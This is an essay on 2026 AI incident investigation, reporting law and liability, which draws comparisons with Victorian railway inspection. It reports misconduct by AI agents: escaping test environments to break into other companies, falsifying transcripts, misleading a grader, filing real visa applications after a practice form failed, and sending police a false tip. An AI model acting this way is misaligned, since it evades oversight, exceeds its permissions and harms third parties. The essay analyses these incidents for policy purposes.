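METR acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. It estimated that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity. Computer resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and others stopped early for unknown reasons. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

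The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised some of what it was doing. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but they could not rule out better forgeries that they had missed. Railway inspectors had to allow for witnesses who lied, but they could trust physical evidence such as a broken rail.

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that took some time to discover, and tended to accept the point of view of the agents whose behaviour they were studying. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run the same model. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected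 them. It said people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

The investigators could not rerun the main model to study its behavior, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They had to ask OpenAI for data and could not search its systems themselves. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them helpful, but had no power to require them to answer.

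METR also disclosed its own conflict of interest. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their main conclusions. In the 1840s, an inspector such as Coddington might have hoped for a job with a railway company. METR's conflict came instead from its reliance on companies' invitations, so no rule about its staff's past employment would have removed it.

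### Whether it set a good precedent

METR had good reasons to call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still going on, gave them unredacted transcripts, and supplied more when they complained of gaps. METR was at OpenAI's offices 16 days after the end of the period it examined, whereas the Railway Inspectorate took more than six weeks to reach Howden in 1840.

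In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published a more critical assessment, Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief accepts that voluntary investigations of this and other incidents produced concrete lessons, but argues that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It also argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports an incident, investigates it independently or uses the results.

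GovAI's criticism is stronger than METR's praise on the point that matters most for prevention. Another developer could learn from METR's report how a large group of agents may behave when they can communicate, but not which of OpenAI's safeguards failed or whether the repairs would work, because the investigators had agreed not to ask. The precedent is also voluntary, so the next company could offer investigators one day instead of six, or not invite them at all.

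### Who had to be told

According to GovAI, officials in California said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The narrow definitions in SB 53 explain this, because a break-in at a software company normally kills or injures nobody and is unlikely to cause harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic.

Deception was probably the closest trigger for a report, since some agents had tried to mislead the program they believed would grade their work. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception might not have applied, because this test measured hacking skill. Even so, OpenAI itself would have judged whether the deception had increased a catastrophic risk enough to require a report.

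OpenAI notified the authorities in the EU, but the EU's rules did not then require anyone to commission an outside investigation. They also do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another. GovAI observes that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies the agents had breached. The official reporting systems had contributed very little to public knowledge.

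### Anthropic's disclosures and the federal definition

Anthropic warned that its models, like OpenAI's, had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed some unusual incidents, including one in which a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the United States State Department between May and August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a department website and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself reported the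 episode to the government.

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have shortened it much. Railway companies usually learned of crashes much sooner. For AI, a reporting deadline needs to come with some duty to look for incidents.

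The White House had set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October. The task force soon said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, to design a process for this disclosure and repair. The next day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, NIST, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

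The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the limits or human oversight that its operator had set up. It counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like a control incident, although nobody had hacked the model.

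Actions that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is sensible because the two problems need different remedies. But a developer may not know whether an attacker was involved until it has investigated. If it had to choose a category before reporting, it might report late or choose wrongly. The task force's broader demand, which covers breaches, hacks and other incidents, avoids this difficulty.

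The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one, and provided channels for reporting both. They advised developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This guidance covers most of what California's short form leaves out. But a developer could ignore all of it without penalty, and one that followed it would be investigating itself.

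Hoefer adds that a report this thorough, which may state what the engineers knew and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent another incident.

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

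OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Hugging Face inquiry | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
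|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Access | Six days on site; data on request | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact anything not already public | Narrow redactions; no veto | Could redact confidential information and request delays |

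These arrangements should make the next inquiry quicker. METR needed three visits in July and August to get a reasonably complete set of records, and it had to ask OpenAI's researchers how they had compiled them. Assessors who already work inside a company know which logs exist and can ask for them before a reset erases any of them. They may also hear of near misses that the company would not have thought worth announcing.

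The comparison with bank examiners is too generous in one respect, because a bank examiner has legal powers and works for the regulator, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. METR now has continuing access to two of the largest developers, so it has more to lose from a quarrel with either. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports reduces the pressure on METR to avoid a quarrel but cannot remove it.

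The White House wanted outside scrutiny to become general practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That could extend scrutiny to developers that had not volunteered for it, but an auditor hired by the developer has some of the same reasons to be tactful as an invited investigator.

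### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

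Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not settle who was right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who sees its confidential information, and an employee who discloses too much to an evaluator may have done something wrong even with good intentions. Whoever was right, an OpenAI engineer questioned by METR now has to consider whether an honest answer might break a company policy, and may say less than the nine researchers did during METR's visits.

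California's protection for AI safety staff would not clearly cover talking to METR, a private organisation, because it applies to people who take certain serious concerns to the attorney general. British railwaymen were in a somewhat better position after 1871, because the law compelled them to reply to an inspector. The Act did not protect them from dismissal, but a company could hardly claim that they should not have talked to him. A legal duty to answer can therefore also help witnesses who are willing to talk.

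### What METR and GovAI proposed

In a post dated 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR had described what it thought an investigation should cover. Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face inquiry closely resembled questions in that post. The inquiry omitted three other topics the post had raised: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the root cause, meaning how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. An inquiry that followed METR's original plan would therefore have gone well beyond describing events.

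GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the American states and the EU. The table pairs each with an event from 2026 that illustrates the need for it.

| GovAI's recommendation | Illustration from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California did not require a report even of a completed break-in |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both happened during tests |
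| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR needed OpenAI's invitation |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to particular agents | Anthropic took until late September to detect a tip its model sent in July |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Resets erased parts of OpenAI's transcripts |
| Encourage early, candid reports by testing safe harbours | Plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a frank report |
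| Require repair plans, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | METR could not examine OpenAI's repairs |

Several of these recommendations depend on one another. An independent investigator can do little if the developer has not kept the evidence, and a developer has less reason to report a near miss promptly if the report may lead to a lawsuit. A legislature that adopted only the first recommendation would probably receive many short, uninformative reports.

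The phrase "sufficiently serious" may be the hardest part to draft. A threshold based on injuries would repeat California's problem, while one based on any unexpected action might bring in thousands of reports from laboratories that deliberately test their models until they fail. The federal definition of a control incident is a possible middle ground because it depends on whether an agent compromised an important limit, not on who was hurt. Even so, officials would have to decide whether 20 visa applications from one model counted as one incident or 20.

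### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act was the first of three serious federal bills on frontier AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same four kinds of "critical safety incident" as California but drops the injury requirement from two of them. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident therefore require no harm. The bill does not define loss of control, so its reach is uncertain.

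| Event | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No report due, according to officials | Probably reportable as loss of control | Control incident |
| 20 visa applications | Almost certainly not reportable | Doubtful | Probably a control incident |
| False tip to police | Almost certainly not reportable | Doubtful | Probably a control incident |

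The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. A June draft had allowed 15 days. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. Unlike the penalties in the California and New York laws, this one would apply to every frontier developer, not only those with large revenues.

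The required report contains almost as little information as California's and need not give the cause, although a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more by regulation. The Under Secretary would publish nothing about individual incidents but would send Congress and the president a yearly summary with names removed, beginning by January 2028.

The bill would give outsiders much better access than METR had. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". That organisation would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any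 material limit on its access. A developer could not quietly exclude its safeguards from the review, as OpenAI did with METR's agreement.

This access is for assessing whether a developer's safeguards are adequate and for monitoring them. Finding out why a particular incident happened is a different task, but an assessor with these rights would be well placed to do it.

The bill's redaction rules improve on the terms METR accepted. Developers could remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but would have to describe and justify what they removed, keep it for five years and send the under secretary an unredacted copy. The drafting is untidy, because under another clause the under secretary receives the yearly audit in redacted form.

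The July text does less to encourage candour. It keeps reports confidential within the department, but state attorneys general can ask to receive them, and those who do can sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. Developers would therefore send their accounts of an incident directly to officials who might take them to court.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the under secretary would also make the rules, receive the incident reports, and license and oversee the verification organisations. If one of those organisations had approved a developer's safeguards shortly before they failed, the under secretary who had licensed it would have some reason to prefer another explanation for the failure. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to report each year on whether the verification organisations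 remained independent of the AI industry, but that review would not cover the under secretary.

### The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The bill would require incident reports and safety frameworks, establish civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. By 4 December its sponsors had released a discussion draft, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

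Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require a licence before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations, whereas SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used or released them, and would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

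For incident investigation, the evaluators are the most useful part of SAFE AI. As government employees already working at the company, they would not need an invitation after an accident and would be less dependent on its goodwill than METR. But they would also have tested the model before its release. If the model then broke into another company, they might have to explain why their own tests had missed the danger, and Colonel Yolland's part in the Tay Bridge inquiry is a warning about that. Whoever granted a MONITOR licence would face the same difficulty.

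The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers that a very long wait at the current pace of AI development. If Congress had passed the bill in the week of the Hugging Face break-in, most of its provisions would still not have applied at the end of 2027.

### A review board and a caucus

A separate bipartisan bill would create a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on 18 November, during a series of technology outages. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

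A board that only reviewed incidents could criticise the regulator as freely as the developer. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, blamed the Federal Aviation Administration after the Washington collision. An AI review board could ask whether a licensing office or a government evaluator had overlooked a warning, which none of the bodies in the other bills could do as comfortably. To be effective, it would need a legal right of access to logs, models and witnesses. Without that right, it would have to negotiate its terms with each developer, as METR did.

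In the meantime, some members of Congress arranged to get information informally. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, citing the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers and help them respond quickly to security incidents, but it cannot compel anyone to attend.

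### The European Commission's plans

The EU already had some of the powers that the American bills would create. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

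Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore examine the safeguards that METR had to leave unexamined. But its task would be to decide whether the companies had broken the AI Act, and a company facing such a fine would have good reason to answer only what the Commission asked.

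The companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts some research, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could act over harm a model caused after its release but not over the same harm caused during a test.

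## 2024 to December 2026: who pays when an AI system causes harm

If the European Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic, the money would go into public funds, much as a deodand went to the Crown. People harmed by an AI system must normally sue for compensation. If they die, their relatives can sue, because every American state has a wrongful-death law like the one Parliament passed in 1846. Some modern courts also compensate relatives for more kinds of loss than Victorian courts did. A California jury can compensate parents for the loss of a child's love and companionship, even if the child would never have supported them financially.

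Families still have to prove that a chatbot was defective or its maker careless, and that this caused the death. After a catastrophe, even a very rich developer might not have enough money to pay the victims.

### The death cases

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, and Google, which had hired the start-up's co-founders in 2024, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

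In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. A jury would still have had to decide whether the design was defective and had caused Sewell's death.

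Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the lawsuit in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by other families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) found no specific terms and no admission of liability in the court filings. As in the Carati railway case of 1853, money ended the dispute before a jury could decide who was at fault.

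Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* combines strict product liability with negligence, wrongful death and other claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

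OpenAI blamed Adam's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). According to the news aggregator Particle News, the company said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek crisis help and that his risk factors predated his use of the chatbot. OpenAI also relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for content other people post. The law probably does not cover text generated by a company's own model.

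More suits followed the Raines', and in February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve cases, including theirs, so that one court could manage the evidence and the common legal questions. The Raines opposed the grouping and OpenAI supported it, according to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over. Five of the eight cases in the original request to group them concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

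By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

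Some victims had never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened Soelberg's delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a separate federal suit over the two deaths, because the state case would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling concerned only which court should hear the dispute.

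Both companies changed their products. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and later introduced parental controls and an expert council. The lawsuits probably made these changes more urgent. But the Federal Trade Commission also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots the next month, and the deaths received wide publicity. The effect of the suits can't be separated from these other pressures on the available evidence, and it is similarly hard to tell how much damages contributed to better railway signalling.

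### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant who wants to use product liability must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American courts had seldom treated software as a product unless it came inside a physical object. Conway's ruling helps the families, but it does not bind a court in California. Recent cases against social media companies may also help them. In March 2026, verdicts in state courts in New Mexico and California held such companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

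Whether ChatGPT counts as a product or a service changes what the Raines must prove. If it is a product, they can argue that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In California they can also show that its design caused the harm, and OpenAI must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If ChatGPT is only a service, they must prove negligence. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a design's risks outweighed its usefulness, so "strict" product liability can be close to negligence in practice.

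Negligence is difficult to prove when an industry has few settled standards. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, illustrates the problem with a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the journey was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, he argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that ran all the usual tests before releasing a model would probably escape liability if a criminal got round the model's safeguards, even if the developer's engineers had known they were weak.

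Proving cause is difficult in a different way. A railway widow seldom knew what the signalman had done, whereas a family suing over a chatbot may have every word of the conversation. For example, Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says the police found no family or emotional cause for the death. A transcript is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it cannot show what Mathias would have done without the chatbot, or which training decision led the model to write what it did.

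A case about medical advice may be easier to decide. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors can tell a jury whether that schedule was dangerous and whether it caused her death.

The company can also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument is weaker if the company had already noticed the danger. In suits over another shooting, the claimants say the gunman opened a second account and continued the same conversations. The claimants'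 law firm, Edelson (2026), says OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police.

AI agents also make it hard to divide responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to make money, and the agent breaks into bank accounts. The user can say he never asked for theft. The business that supplied the agent can say it did not change the model, and the developer can point to the user's careless instruction or the business's poor controls. The victim may never find out that an AI system was involved. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted on its own, but they can still blame one another.

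### New liability laws

The European Union has done the most to reduce these difficulties. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, though it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

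Suppose a health app tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. If her family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records, such as test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume the app was defective. If it complies but the records are too technical for the family to prove its case, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows they are likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

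The railway passenger Carpue benefited from a similar inference in 1842, when the company failed to explain his crash. But the Directive keeps a version of the defence that defeated Readhead's claim after a wheel with a hidden flaw broke on his train. Under it, a company can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. AI developers will probably use it often, since they admit they do not fully understand their models.

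Only individuals can claim under the Directive. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped such a company by making it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some negligence claims, to link a defendant's fault to what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs these claims.

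The United States has no federal equivalent. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call the draft's liability regime ambitious and note that neither this bill nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws.

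A rule about third parties would suit the Hugging Face break-in well, because OpenAI had not intended it and Hugging Face had no part in the test. It would help the Raines less, because Adam Raine was a user. Adams was a third party, but her son killed her, so her estate would have to argue that encouraging his delusions counted as an action against her.

### A firm worth 100

Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would then pay for foreseeable harm arising from that danger, however careful it had been. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a company could follow every recognised practice and still release a dangerous model. If victims had to prove negligence, they would bear the resulting losses themselves. Strict liability would instead give the company,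 which knows more about the model than any court or regulator, a financial reason to consider whether to release it at all.

This reasoning works for harm that a company can afford to compensate. Suppose a firm worth 100 has ten accidents a year, each causing harm of 1, so it pays 10 a year. A safety measure that costs 2 and prevents half the accidents saves it 5, so it buys the measure. Railway companies were roughly in this position with passengers. Accidents were frequent, each crash had identifiable victims, and the company could still pay even after a disaster such as the Tay Bridge collapse.

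Now suppose the same firm has no small accidents but faces a 1 per cent chance each year of causing harm of 10,000. The expected harm is 100 a year. But the firm is worth only 100 and cannot pay more than that, so its expected payment is at most 1 a year. A measure costing 10 that halved the risk would prevent expected harm of 50 but save the firm at most 0.5, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it. Strict liability does not change this result, because the obstacle is the firm's limited assets, not the difficulty of proving fault.

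The harm could double to 20,000 without increasing the damages. Directors might still act out of conscience or fear for their reputations, but the damages would give them no further reason to act.

### Weil's proposal for smaller accidents

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, before a catastrophe happens. Suppose an AI system recruiting patients for a drug trial struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the deception also suggests that a more capable system might do something much worse. Weil would therefore add punitive damages to reflect the risk of a catastrophe that no insurer could cover.

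If a catastrophe causes harm H and n such warning shots occur for each catastrophe, the company should pay an extra H/n for each warning shot. This works only if the company can pay that much. The table uses the company worth 100 and a catastrophe that causes harm of 10,000.

| Warning shots per catastrophe | Extra damages needed for each | Can the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 100 | 100 | Only by giving up everything it has |
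| 10 | 1,000 | No; it can pay at most a tenth |

In the first row, the firm would expect ten warning shots a year and a total bill of about 100, which is its entire value. It would have to make the system much safer or withdraw it. In the last row, it would expect one warning shot every ten years and could pay no more than 100 for it. That averages about 10 a year, against expected harm of 100. Weil accepts this limit and says that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

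American law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the injured patients received 1 in compensation, punitive damages could usually reach just under the 10 in the first row, far below the 100 in the second. A later decision prevents juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. Weil can argue that the Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused. But to apply the proposal fully, a court would have to go well beyond the usual awards.

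### Objections to strict liability

The main economic objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* bases this objection on American history. In the mid-twentieth century, judges extended strict liability to ordinary products, hoping that companies would compete to make them safer. The essay argues that lawsuits multiplied, vaccine makers left the market and towns removed diving boards from swimming pools. Medical malpractice premiums rose by 30 per cent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s.

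Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Malpractice claims normally require negligence, so they are weak evidence about the effects of strict liability. The essay opens with a man who won damages after blaming the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and calls the scientific case against the product almost non-existent. It does not mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The essay also acknowledges that nobody knows how many lives strict liability saved. Even so, the vaccine example is a fair warning that makers may abandon a product whose benefits to society far exceed its profits.

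Weil replies that liability would slow developers only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down. This reply is sound if the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits. It is less convincing for a model that helps scientists understand a disease, for example, because people who never pay the developer also benefit. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the value. A government could correct this by subsidizing useful research, which would cost money but would not make victims bear the losses.

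Vague standards are a problem under either rule. Negligence requires a jury to decide what counts as reasonable care when the technology's makers disagree about what it requires. Strict liability avoids that question, but a jury must still decide what caused the harm, and Hyperdimensional doubts that ordinary jurors can do this reliably. Weil's punitive damages would be harder still to decide, because the court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by setting fixed sums for certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, though these would be arbitrary too.

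Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under a negligence rule, a developer may also avoid investigating or recording a danger because the record could later help a claimant. Strict liability weakens this incentive, since the developer would have to pay whether or not it knew of the danger. But a frank record could still help prove what caused the harm or justify punitive damages, so some incentive remains.

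Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should support regulation, not replace it. Courts may take years to develop a rule, and most claims settle first, as Garcia's did. Liability may also favour the developers that most underestimate the danger of their models, because they will worry least about releasing them. Weil has more faith in liability, since regulators cannot yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe. But for rare catastrophes the case for regulation is stronger, because a regulator can order the firm worth 100 to buy the measure costing 10, whereas a court can only take what is left of the firm afterwards.

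### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make more money available. If the law required the firm worth 100 to carry cover of 1,000, a fair premium would be at least 1 per cent of the cover, or 10 a year. That is ten times the most the firm would expect to pay without insurance, but only a tenth of the expected harm. The premium would make the firm safer only if the insurer could tell careful developers from careless ones and charged them different prices.

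Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. These optional clauses do not mean that AI is uninsurable, but a business may not realise that its ordinary policy no longer covers its chatbot until it needs to claim.

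Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered insurance against poor performance by AI systems since 2018, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors in 2025. Such policies mostly suit businesses with many small and separate risks. A railway insurer could rely on a crash in Kent having no effect on trains in Scotland, but one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could not afford this.

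One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but not if it is to make companies prevent disasters. In the example, a cap of 1,000 would help victims collect ten times what the firm is worth, but the firm would still ignore most of the harm.

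### When nobody has a claim

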